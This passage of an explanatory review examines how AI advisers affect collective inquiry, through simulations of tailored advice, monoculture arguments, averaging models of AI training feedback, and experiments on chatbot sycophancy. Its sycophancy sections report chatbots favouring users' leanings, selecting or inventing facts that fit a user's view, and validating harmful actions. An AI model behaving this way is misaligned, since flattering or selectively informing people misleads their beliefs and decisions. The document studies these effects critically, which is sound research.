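Tailoring did less well in an earlier version of the AI simulation, reported in O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues' *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (2025). The AI advised on only four of the 20 decisions, and each decision depended on five others. The tailored AI tried all 16 combinations of those four decisions and recommended the best one for the team that asked.

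When teams asked the AI in a quarter of the rounds they didn't spend copying, the community with tailored advice did best, early and late. When teams asked in three-quarters of those rounds, the tailored-advice community still led early but ended up behind the community with no AI. The community with uniform advice came last at both rates.

This seems to happen because this AI runs out of new advice. Once a team has adopted the best combination of the four decisions, asking again achieves nothing until the team changes one of the other 16. O'Brien and colleagues found that a query brought large gains early on and often almost none in later rounds. With a 25% chance of copying, a team that asks in three-quarters of its other rounds spends most of its time requesting advice it already has. It explores in only 19% of all rounds, compared with 56% for a team that asks in a quarter of its other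 rounds.

In the 2026 version, tailored advice remained useful at higher use rates. Its AI covers ten decisions and suggests one change at a time, so it takes longer to run out of advice. The teams also need it more because, unlike the 2025 teams, they can't change every decision by themselves. This explanation is plausible, but neither study isolates these differences. As in the 2025 version, performance in the 2026 simulations first rose and then fell as use increased, whichever kind of AI the teams had, so a community can ask too much. The ideal amount of asking also depends on the problem. When O'Brien and colleagues made each decision depend on ten others instead of five, more frequent use of the tailored AI became beneficial.

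At the higher use rate, the community that did best in the 2025 study had the tailored AI in only half its teams. The teams with the AI found large improvements early, which their neighbours copied. The teams without it kept exploring and later found improvements that the AI users could copy. This worked because teams could see and copy a neighbour's complete strategy. Others can't benefit in this way when people keep what they learn from an AI to themselves.

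A team deciding whether to ask the AI has little reason to consider any of this, because the team that asks gets the early gains, while the loss of exploration affects everyone later. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* raises this as a possible tragedy of the commons, in which people acting in their own interest deplete a shared resource, but does not model it. Career incentives may also push scientists to use AI. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who use AI become research leaders 1.4 years earlier than those who don't, though this is only an association.

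### What the adviser would have to know

The tailored AI in the 2026 simulation has exact information about how much each possible change would help. Fazelpour and colleagues also tested a version that sometimes recommends a change at random. It did slightly worse, but the overall pattern was the same.

This is a mild test, because a mistake does little harm in the model. The team immediately sees the true value of any change, rejects a bad one and loses a single round. A clinician who has seen only ten patients can't be sure of a change's true value, and may keep one that does harm. In research, the damage from a bad method may appear only years later, after other teams have built on it. The researchers acknowledge that people tend to want AI advice on the matters where they are least able to judge it.

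The mistakes in this test are also random, so two teams rarely get the same bad suggestion. Real models tend to err in the same direction for everyone. A tailored AI that overrated one kind of compound would recommend it in many different situations, with reasons tailored to each, so its advice would look varied but contain the same error. Neither simulation covers this case, which could remove much of the advantage of tailoring.

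The AI must also know the user's situation, because tailored advice becomes uniform when users leave out what makes their situations different. In the simulation the AI reads all 20 decisions, but real teams would have to describe theirs, and much of what a laboratory or clinic does is habit that nobody has written down. If the trailing team in the drug example forgets to mention that its health workers have no refrigerators, the AI will recommend the potent compound, as a uniform adviser would. Fazelpour and colleagues expect that describing research practices fully enough would take much institutional work, including new standards for documenting them.

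The teams in the model also have no beliefs that could be wrong, so tailored advice can't reinforce their prejudices. The researchers therefore warn against reading their results as a general endorsement of personalization.

There is little evidence from people, and most of it concerns other tasks. The proposal to personalize advice comes from *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's experiments, AI advice made individuals more accurate but their choices more alike, so they contributed less knowledge that the AI lacked. Simulations based on the data suggested that groups with AI advice would be far less effective than groups without it, and that personalizing the advice would help.

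*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) studied AI agents that chose things such as films on people's behalf. Personalized agents' choices were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than the people's own. But the choices became less distinctive and less varied when the agents used a person's previous choices in the same domain instead of a general summary of their conversations with ChatGPT. These choices were matters of taste, with no correct answer, so the study provides little evidence about inquiry. It does suggest that the effect of personalization depends on what the AI knows about the user, and that more specific information doesn't always increase variety.

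Results from NK landscapes may also fail to carry over to people. The 2025 and 2026 models both build on Lazer and Friedman's simulation. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), like Barkoczi and Galesic, reports that Mason and Watts's experiment with people contradicted that simulation's results. People don't follow the simulated agents' rules, and they might use AI advice differently, for example by adapting a recommendation that doesn't quite fit instead of rejecting it.

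### The illusion of exploratory breadth

The idea behind the uniform AI comes from *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). Messeri and Crockett argue there that AI tools could lead to a "monoculture of knowing", in which one way of asking and answering questions crowds out the others. Such a science would be efficient but vulnerable, like a field planted with a single crop, because one weakness could affect all of it.

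Messeri and Crockett expect scientists to have trouble noticing this. Scientists under an "illusion of exploratory breadth" believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools are good at testing. A large increase in new findings can strengthen the illusion, because a field that publishes more than ever doesn't seem to be narrowing. Messeri and Crockett give a precedent from before the current AI tools. When social scientists took up online studies, they used questionnaires more, which are easy to put online, and observed behaviour directly less often. The convenience of the method influenced which research questions they asked.

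AI tools can also hide the choices that went into them. Building one involves dozens or even hundreds of judgements, such as which data to train it on and what to measure in place of something nobody can observe directly. Its builders may know why they made these choices and where they stop being reasonable. A team that adopts the tool because it can't afford to build its own sees only the output, and may conclude that the tool's approach is the only way to study the problem.

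The simulation tests part of this argument. The uniform AI passes on the leader's computational choices without the other decisions that made them successful, much as a popular tool spreads without its builders' assumptions. The results support Messeri and Crockett when the success of the computational choices depends on those other decisions. When it doesn't, the results are evidence against a general fear of monoculture, because borrowing a method whose hidden assumptions don't matter is an easy way to improve.

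The model leaves out the illusion itself, a team's belief that it has searched more widely than it has. The simulation also fixes in advance which decisions AI can help with, although these change as tools develop. In a 2024 interview in Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett said that AI tools could not address qualitative research, but other researchers were already proposing language models for interpreting text and other qualitative data. As tools improve, they may help with more questions, but people may also be quicker to assume that they can help with every question.

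In some runs, most of the teams' own expertise lay in the computational half. These runs are the closest the simulation comes to a field drifting towards questions that suit AI. The teams explored mainly where the AI could already help them, and tailored advice benefited them less than it did teams that concentrated on the other half. No adviser could make up for the decisions these teams neglected, because it had no advice on them.

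## When advice agrees with the person who asks

The simulated research teams had no opinions, so an AI could tailor its advice only to their problem. Clinicians do have opinions about the two treatments, and their questions often reveal them, so an AI could also tailor its advice to those opinions. One way to check for this is to keep the patient the same and change only the clinician's opinion. If the advice changes, the AI is tailoring it to the opinion.

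Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran a test like this on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o. For 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, they wrote opening messages in pairs that differed only in the choice the user was leaning towards. The models were 23 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it supported the user's leaning. This selective support is a form of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy.

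### How one model gives people different pictures

Even a neutral AI will give a one-sided answer to a one-sided question. If a clinician asks about the advantages of a new treatment and a colleague asks about its risks, each gets a list that may be accurate but covers only one side.

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether chatting encourages such questions. They had 115 Americans look up a political issue, such as universal health care, using either a conventional search engine or a GPT-4 chatbot, both of which drew on the same balanced set of documents. The share of queries that favoured the person's existing view exceeded the share that went against it by about 15 percentage points among chatbot users, but by only 1.5 points among search-engine users. This did not make the chatbot users' attitudes more extreme or their essays more one-sided. But when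 they later read one article from each side, they showed a stronger preference than search-engine users for the article they already agreed with.

In a second experiment, the researchers secretly biased the chatbot. The difference rose to 43 points when the chatbot supported the user's view, compared with 16 when it was neutral and 12 when it opposed the user. Agreement therefore led people to seek more support for their views, while opposition did little to broaden their questions. Users did not rate the agreeable chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

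An AI that remembers earlier conversations can favor a person's opinion even when they don't ask a leading question. If a clinician praised a new treatment last month, the AI may answer a neutral question about it today as if the clinician had repeated the praise.

Training also encourages agreement. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, which makes highly rated kinds of reply more common, and people often give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

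But users may not want ever more agreement. When Conlon and Schwardmann told their chatbots to be more supportive, participants found them less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

### The eight clinicians with an agreeable adviser

After the bad first round on the ring, clinicians 1 and 3 had each seen two bad batches. They fell from 0.60 to 0.40 and gave up B, although it was the better treatment. Now suppose they discuss the results with an AI that plays down whatever counts against the treatment they favour. It might suggest that the patients were unusually ill, or that ten patients are too few to judge by. If this leads a clinician to give each unwelcome batch half its proper weight, the batch multiplies the odds by the square root of the usual factor:

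$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\left(\sqrt{\frac{81}{121}}\right)^{2}\approx 1.004$$

This gives both clinicians a degree of belief of 0.501, so they keep prescribing B. Clinician 2, who saw three bad batches, falls to 0.45 and still gives up B. Seven of the eight clinicians therefore keep testing B, compared with five without the AI. When those seven get good results in the next round, clinician 2 returns to B one round earlier than without the AI, despite giving the results only half their weight.

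On the complete network, the same AI adviser would not have saved B, because all eight would have seen the three bad batches and their confidence in B would have fallen to 0.45. To keep it at 0.501, the adviser would have had to reduce bad news to a third of its weight.

The same adviser is bad for a clinician who favours B when B is the worse treatment. Suppose B helps only 45% of patients. About a quarter of the batches of ten patients will still contain more recoveries than failures, and the clinician counts those in full. Because unfavourable batches get only half weight, they barely outweigh the favourable ones, and confidence in B falls only about a tenth as fast as it should. If unfavourable batches get less than 44% of their proper weight, the clinician becomes, on average, more confident in the worse treatment.

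The arithmetic is the same for a clinician who wrongly favours A while a neighbour reports results with B. If unwelcome results get less than 44% of their weight, two neighbours with opposite views can read the same results and, on average, move further apart. Useful stubbornness then turns into fragmentation. The limit depends on how clear the evidence is, and with batches of 100 patients it is about 8%.

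### When confirmation bias helps a group

People also discount unwelcome evidence when no AI is involved. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) explain a model from their 2024 study in which moderate confirmation bias helps a group.

Their agents choose between options with success rates of 0.5 and 0.499, try one of them 1,000 times a round, and report the results to everybody. Each agent accepts its own results in full. When a colleague reports a result, the agent works out how probable that result is given its own beliefs, λ, and accepts it with probability

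$$p_{\text{accept}}=\lambda^{t}$$

where t is the strength of the bias. If t is 0, the agent accepts everything. If t is 0.5, it accepts a result with a λ of 0.1 only 32% of the time.

As t rose from 0 to 0.75, more groups agreed on the better option. Agents who favoured it were slower to abandon it after bad luck, so the group tested both options for longer. Groups also took longer to agree. All the unbiased groups agreed within 10,000 rounds, while some of the most biased groups had not agreed after 30,000.

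Part of this benefit may come from agents hearing less. For an agent who expects a success rate near 0.5, λ is at most about 2.5%, because any exact result of 1,000 trials is improbable. With t at 0.5, such an agent ignores about five-sixths of even the reports that best fit its beliefs, which is rather like having fewer links. But bias also helped in a version of the 2024 study's model where agents considered only which option a result supported, so reduced communication can't be the whole explanation. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, also found a benefit in a different model, where agents learn from one another's choices and rewards.

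The benefit depends on agents always having some chance of accepting unwelcome evidence. In another version of Gabriel and O'Connor's model, agents reject every result that seems less probable than a fixed cutoff. Some groups then split permanently, and a strict cutoff leaves fewer agents with true beliefs. Zollman found a similar problem with agents who were too stubborn, except that here more time would not help.

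The adviser in the clinicians' example is more harmful than this kind of bias in one respect. A clinician who discusses patients with an agreeable AI can explain away their own results, which Gabriel and O'Connor's agents can't do.

### How distrust makes a split permanent

People may also discount evidence because of who reports it. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, studied this with bandit agents who all see one another's results but trust a colleague less if the colleague's beliefs are further from their own. An agent who hears a report of some evidence, E, believes the report with probability

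$$P_f(E)=1-\min(1,\,d\,m)\,\bigl(1-P_i(E)\bigr)$$

Here d is the distance between the two agents' degrees of belief, m is how quickly trust falls as that distance grows, and $P_i(E)$ is how probable the agent thought the evidence was before hearing the report. If the two agree exactly, d is 0 and the agent is certain the report is true. Once d times m reaches 1, the agent ignores the report.

Suppose m is 2 and B helps either 60% or 40% of patients. An enthusiast who gives the 60% figure a probability of 0.6 tries B on ten patients, and seven recover. The enthusiast's probability rises to 0.88. A sceptic who starts at 0.3 would move to 0.68 with full trust in the result, but because of distrust moves only to 0.45. The gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the sceptic will trust the enthusiast's next report less.

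A sceptic who starts only slightly lower, at 0.25, rises to 0.36. The gap is now 0.52, which exceeds the limit, so the sceptic will ignore everything the enthusiast reports from then on. The sceptic also prescribes A, which produces no evidence about B. Only a third person with beliefs between theirs could change the sceptic's mind.

Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the groups split permanently, 40% agreed on the better option and 10% agreed on the worse one. When m was only 1, no split was permanent, but agreement took two to three times as long as with full trust. They think the dispute over chronic Lyme disease is probably a real example of such a split. Doctors disagree about whether the infection survives a short course of antibiotics and whether a long course helps. Both sides treat patients and can read the same studies, but each discounts the other's evidence.

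In older "bounded confidence" models, people have opinions but no evidence. In Hegselmann and Krause's model, each person repeatedly averages their opinion with those within a certain distance of it. Suppose four people hold opinions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and the distance is 0.35. They settle into two camps, at 0.15 and 0.65. If a fifth person at 0.4, close enough to average with everyone, joins before they start, all five agree on 0.4 after two rounds. *Social networks, confirmation bias and shock elections* (2020) finds a similar break in a model of confirmation bias. When the bias exceeds a certain strength, which depends on the network and on people's starting beliefs, some people become isolated and the network fragments.

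Distrust can also protect a group. O'Connor and Weatherall cite Holman and Bruner's model, in which agents do better if they learn to ignore a biased source. But distrust causes trouble when people treat disagreement as the sign of bias. An agreeable AI makes this mistake easier because it can move two clinicians' views apart in private, and each will then find the other less credible when they next speak. People may also get used to being agreed with. A three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, found that sycophantic AI changed how users approached their closest relationships, though these are quite different from relationships between clinicians.

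### Belief spirals in an ideal reasoner

A sycophantic AI can mislead even users who are neither biased nor careless. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who always updates by Bayes' rule.

The user starts out undecided about some claim, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user voices one of two opinions, choosing each with a probability equal to their degree of belief in it. The chatbot has two new facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. When replying impartially, it passes on one of them at random. When replying sycophantically, it passes on whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, inventing it if necessary. The user treats every reply as impartial.

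The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Hardly any did with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply out of ten raised the risk significantly. Although all the users started with the same belief, the same chatbot could make some nearly certain of the truth and others nearly certain of the falsehood. This happened because the early rounds favoured one opinion by chance, the user then voiced that opinion more often, and the chatbot in turn supported it more often.

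Making the chatbot truthful reduced the risk but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which true fact to mention. At least one of the two facts supports the false opinion 64% of the time. If every reply is sycophantic in this way, a user who is more than 71% sure of the falsehood will, on average, become surer. If half the replies are impartial, that threshold rises to 92%.

Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how much. Such users spiralled less often. But they had more trouble detecting sycophancy when the chatbot selected true facts than when it made things up, so the truthful chatbot misled them more effectively.

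The model's results depend heavily on the user hearing from nobody else. If the naive user also got impartial facts from another source, one for every reply from the always-sycophantic but truthful chatbot, the turning point would again be 92%. With two facts per reply, there would be no turning point, and the user would tend towards the truth from any starting belief. A clinician who also reads colleagues' results is therefore much safer than one who asks only an AI, provided the clinician still trusts those colleagues.

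Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases, documented by the Human Line Project, in which people became highly confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. We can learn little from this count about how often this happens, or how far ordinary users' beliefs shift.

### What agreeable advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments by Rathje, Ye and colleagues with 3,285 people. Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026) describes the method. Participants briefly discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal health care with a chatbot instructed either to validate or to challenge their views. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. Validation made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and challenges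 had the opposite effect.

The third experiment tested one-sided facts and validation separately. The facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable, so a more neutral tone alone would do little to prevent the change. People also saw the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. The same tendency to trust sources that share one's views polarizes the agents in O'Connor and Weatherall's model.

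The first two experiments included a chatbot with no special instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann report that this standard version had no effect on political attitudes. The experiments are good evidence of what a strongly sycophantic AI can do, but not good evidence that ordinary chatbots were doing it.

Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to apologize or put things right, by up to 28% according to The Decoder. Neither a neutral tone nor knowing that the reply came from an AI changed this effect. According to the study's 2025 preprint, participants also became more convinced that they were in the right, and this effect was larger among people with a favourable view of AI. The experiments compared the sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic one, so they can't show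 whether people would have been better off with no AI.

The experiment closest to collective inquiry used a task with a right answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule about sets of numbers. In this sort of task, if the rule is "even numbers" and someone guesses "even numbers that rise by two", examples like 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24 won't reveal the mistake because they fit both. An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery and raised confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. People who instead saw examples chosen without regard to their guess were five times as likely to find the rule. The ordinary chatbot did harm here, unlike in the political experiments, perhaps because people had to find the counterexample themselves and the AI kept offering examples that fitted their guess.

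### Dialogues that reduce false beliefs

An AI can respond to a person's opinions without agreeing with them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to each person. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too. The researchers have since deposited a correction archive of the study's data, and its summary still reports that many believers can change their minds.

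Later experiments found similar effects. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the procedure with 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 people, tested whether it mattered that the arguments came from an AI, and found that it didn't. Belief also fell when people thought they were talking to a human, which suggests the arguments themselves were persuasive (Dolan 2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*). Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the method to beliefs with a long history of prejudice behind them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also took part in that study, so it is not an independent replication.

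People may also resist an AI less than they would a human opponent. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people saw chatbots as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Rathje and colleagues, however, found that people considered disagreeable chatbots highly biased. The way a chatbot disagrees may explain the difference. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots disagreed with people respectfully, and some participants did not notice the disagreement.

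These dialogues show that private advice can bring people back to evidence that their friends have failed to convey. But researchers had set the AI up to argue against the belief, and a believer who asks an ordinary chatbot for supporting evidence may have a very different conversation. An AI that can persuade many people to give up a false belief could also persuade them to adopt one, as the experiment with opinionated writing assistants suggests.

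### Do chatbots pull people together or apart?

Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment tested how ordinary chatbots affect people who lean in opposite directions. Each of their 1,510 US participants faced ten of the 30 decisions. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chose immediately or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before choosing.

In these conversations, 62% of the considerations the standard chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together. Without a chatbot, their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The gap shrank significantly in ten of the 30 tasks and grew in only one. Of 249 experts the team surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

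The likely reason is that the other 38% of the considerations were new to people. Someone who leans one way has probably overlooked some reasons for leaning the other way, so one of those may affect them more than several familiar reasons. After talking to the chatbot, participants also made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller on tasks with a right answer, which suggests that they were learning something. When the researchers told the chatbot to support the user's leaning, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%. The chatbot then no longer moved people towards the middle, but it did not leave them further apart than they would have been without it.

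Most of these decisions were new to the participants and had little to do with their identity. On political questions, the effect seems weaker. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between people and language models with deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue with one another. About 44% of the people who talked to an AI said it had changed their views. But the gap between the parties did not shrink measurably, while in the polls it narrowed significantly. The polls involved different people and took place earlier, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that people can change their minds in private without moving closer to their opponents.

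People also use AI to write to one another. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that an AI that goes along with what others have just said will strengthen shared views in a like-minded group, but may soften a reply to a political opponent. Strengthening shared views could be the more common effect, since online political discussions tend to bring like-minded people together.

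### What decides between variety, division and agreement

Stubbornness helps a group only if some of the stubborn people favour the option that needs testing. The typical clinician in the original example leaned towards the old treatment. An agreeable AI would confirm that choice for most of the three hundred, and hardly anyone would try the new one. This would happen even if the AI had no bias of its own. An agreeable AI can preserve a variety of opinions if people already hold them, but if everyone starts with the same opinion, it will preserve that instead.

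When opinions do differ, the group's prospects depend on how much weight people give contrary results and whether they still hear about them. An adviser that makes people a little slow to give up on B can keep them using it until better results arrive. If it makes them discount contrary evidence too heavily, or distrust everyone who reports it, they stop changing their minds and the split becomes permanent. Larger trials and colleagues with views between the two sides make this less likely.

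When AI tells people things they had overlooked, it is more likely to pull them towards the same view, because everyone hears much the same points. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, this made people more accurate as well as more alike. As with any homogenization, whether it would also help the clinicians depends on whether they have already tested both treatments.

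## When the adviser learns from the people it advises

Developers retrain AIs on text written by people, many of whom had already consulted an AI. Suppose an AI persuades a few hundred clinicians that the old treatment is better, and they repeat this in articles and online discussions. The training data for the next version will then contain more support for the old treatment, although nobody has treated any more patients.

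People's beliefs enter the AI's training data, the AI's answers shape what people believe, and those beliefs return as training data. This feedback loop could be useful because it passes what clinicians have learned to the AI and, through the AI, to other clinicians. But it can also make an opinion look better supported each time it goes round.

### An AI that averages its users

Daron Acemoglu, Tianyi Lin, Asuman Ozdaglar and James Siderius add this loop to Golub and Jackson's averaging model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. In the model, people start with independent, equally precise estimates that are right on average, and repeatedly average them with what they hear.

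The AI starts with no information of its own, and its output is a single number, $a$. It learns from a weighted average of people's current estimates:

$$m(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(t)$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is person i's estimate in round t. The training weight $\alpha_i$ is the share of the training data that reflects this person's beliefs, so it is larger for people who write a lot or are easy to find online. From the second round on, the AI and the people influence each other:

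$$a(t+1)=r\,a(t)+(1-r)\,m(t)$$

$$p_i(t+1)=(1-b_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t)+b_i\,a(t)$$

The number r measures how slowly the AI changes. If r is 0.9, the AI moves a tenth of the way towards people's current beliefs in each round. Reliance, $b_i$, is the weight that person i gives to the AI. $T_{ij}$ is the share of the remaining weight that person i gives to person j, and people can also give some of this weight to themselves.

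Everybody ends up with the same estimate. The best estimate the group could have reached with the information it had is the plain average of all the starting estimates. The learning gap is the distance between these two estimates. The AI helps if it makes the learning gap smaller than it would be without AI.

Suppose three clinicians estimate how many days a treatment takes to work, and their estimates are 9, 6 and 3. They give one another equal weight, so without an AI they agree on 6 after one round, and the learning gap is zero. Now add an AI whose training data over-represents the first clinician, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Its first output is

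$$0.6\times 9+0.2\times 6+0.2\times 3=7.2$$

By then the clinicians have reached 6 among themselves. If r and b are both 0.5, the AI and the clinicians each move halfway towards the other, meet at 6.6 and stay there. The first clinician's starting estimate now has 47% of the influence on the result, and the other two have 27% each.

If r is 0.9 instead, they settle on 7.0. For these three clinicians, the final estimate is always

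$$6+1.2\times\frac{b}{b+1-r}$$

so an AI that updates more slowly does more damage. The clinicians had already found the right answer by talking to one another, and a fast AI would have picked it up from them. A slow one holds on to its first output while they keep moving towards it.

No AI could have improved these clinicians' discussion. An AI of this kind can correct a human network only when some people in it already have too much influence.

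### Two groups that seldom talk

Suppose 200 of the 300 clinicians work in cities and 100 in rural areas, and two clinicians from the same group are ten times as likely to be in contact as two from different groups. Acemoglu and colleagues call this ratio homophily; we can call it segregation. City clinicians hold 67% of the information, so they should have 67% of the influence. But a city clinician has 1.75 times as many contacts as a rural clinician, which gives the city group 78% of the influence.

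An AI can correct this. If r is 0.5, everybody gives the AI half their weight, and two-thirds of its training data comes from city clinicians, then the city clinicians' influence falls to 69%. In this example, the AI reduces the learning gap if the city share of the data is between 51% and 78%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a range of helpful weights always exists when the segregation and each group's reliance are fixed and known.

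In practice nobody knows them exactly, and the same AI can do harm if the two groups rely on it differently. The following figures come from applying the model with r at 0.5 and two-thirds city data throughout:

| Weight given to the AI | City clinicians' influence | Distance from the ideal 67% |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 11 points |
| Both groups: 50% | 69% | 2 points |
| Rural 50%, city none | 85% | 19 points |
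| City 90%, rural none | 53% | 14 points |

When only the rural clinicians use the AI, they listen less to one another and more to an adviser that mostly repeats city opinion. When only the city clinicians use it, they hear much more rural opinion than they otherwise would, and the correction goes too far.

To address this uncertainty, Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether a single choice of training weights can improve learning across a whole range of segregation levels, however much each of the two groups relies on the AI. Their main theorem shows that the answer depends on how fast the AI updates. Such weights exist if it updates more slowly than a certain threshold, but no sizeable set of weights works if it updates faster. A fast AI closely follows people's current beliefs, which already reflect the larger group's excess influence, so it feeds that distortion back to them.

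The theorem covers strongly segregated groups, and its proof puts the threshold for r at 0.5 or higher. If one group is twice as large as the other and segregation could be anywhere from 5 to 41, the formulas in the proof give a threshold of about 0.98, so the AI can move at most about 2% of the way towards people's current beliefs in each round. With r at 0.99, any city share between about 58% and 69% would reduce the gap in every case.

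This is consistent with the example of the three clinicians, where slower updating made things worse. The theorem is about whether good training weights exist, whereas the three clinicians had an AI with bad ones. Slow updating shields the AI's weights from what happens among its users, which helps if the weights are good but prevents users from correcting bad ones.

It is hard to tell which side of the threshold real systems are on. A round in the model is one exchange of views among people, so an AI retrained every few months may be slow compared with colleagues who talk every day. But an AI that searches the web before answering can pick up an opinion within hours of somebody posting it, without being retrained.

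One might try to help the rural clinicians by collecting more data from them. Acemoglu and colleagues studied this for groups that rely on the AI equally. Giving the majority too much weight (over 80% in this example) always makes learning worse, and the harm grows with segregation. But giving the minority extra weight helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. Suppose 40% of the data comes from city clinicians, everyone gives the AI a weight of 5%, and r is 0.5. If the groups mix freely, the city clinicians already have the correct influence, 67%, and the AI lowers it to 64%. With a segregation of 10, the AI lowers their influence from 78% to 69%, a large improvement. With a segregation of 100, it lowers their influence from 80%, which is 13 points too high, to 52%, which is 15 points too low, because the rural clinicians hear so little from the city that even a lightly used AI can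 outweigh the ordinary exchange between the groups.

### One AI for everything, or one for each topic

The clinicians could also have several advisers, each learning from the people who know a particular subject. Acemoglu and colleagues call these advisers local aggregators, and include newspapers and professional bodies as well as specialized AI systems. They compare local aggregators with a single global AI, using two topics and two groups, where each group has first-hand information about only one topic.

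Say the city clinicians know about a rare cancer and the rural ones about pesticide poisoning. On each topic the informed group starts at the right answer, which the model sets at 100, while the other group starts at 0. A local AI trains only on the informed group, which also relies on it more than the other group does. With the same group sizes and segregation as before, r at 0.5, and the informed group giving its local AI a weight of 50% and the other group 25%, the final estimates are:

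| | Cancer | Pesticide poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78 | 22 |
| One global AI, two-thirds city data, 50% reliance | 69 | 31 |
| A local AI for each topic | 95 | 82 |

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local AIs always do better than no AI on both topics, and that replacing them with a global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. In this set-up, the global AI's two scores always add up to 100, so any training weights that raise one score lower the other. The local AIs' scores always add up to more than 100, so the global AI cannot match them on both topics.

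But this result depends on the model's definition of a global AI as one that uses the same training weights for every topic. An AI that learned about pesticides mainly from rural clinicians and about cancer mainly from city clinicians would count as two local AIs, even if one company sold it as a single product. Real models may already work partly like this, since people tend to write about what they know. The result also depends heavily on the uninformed clinicians' zeros, which everybody averages in as if they were evidence. A clinician who has never seen a case of pesticide poisoning might well say nothing about it, and a local AI would then have much less error to correct. The theorem gives a good reason to learn about each topic from the people who know it, but only a weak reason to have many small AI companies instead of a few large ones.

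### What an averaging model can't show

Nobody in this model receives evidence after the start. The model therefore describes how a group pools what its members already know, and has little bearing on the clinicians' original problem, where they learn about a treatment only by using it. No group in the model can give up an option too early, because nobody is testing anything. A learning gap of zero also does not mean that the group is right. If all three clinicians happened to treat patients who recovered unusually slowly, they could pool their estimates perfectly and still be wrong.

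The assumptions also guarantee agreement, because everyone hears from everyone else, at least indirectly, and always moves towards what they hear. They rule out groups like O'Connor and Weatherall's, which split because people stop trusting those who disagree. So the model provides no evidence that a shared AI would prevent fragmentation.

The paper may also understate how much an AI can help, because the AI it models draws only on its users' beliefs, whereas a real one can also learn from the published results of large trials. The paper doesn't cover competing global AIs or people who adjust how much they rely on each one, and leaves both to future research.

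The assumption that agents average their beliefs with those of their peers is questionable, at least for AI agents. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small language models changed their minds in 73,080 controlled exchanges. Each model started with a stated degree of belief in a claim, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. In most exchanges, it then heard a peer's figure. An averaging agent would always land between the two figures, but 22% to 68% of the new answers, depending on the model, fell outside that range. Some of this was drift that occurred even when a model heard from nobody, but 4% to 38% of the answers were outside the range in a way drift could not explain.

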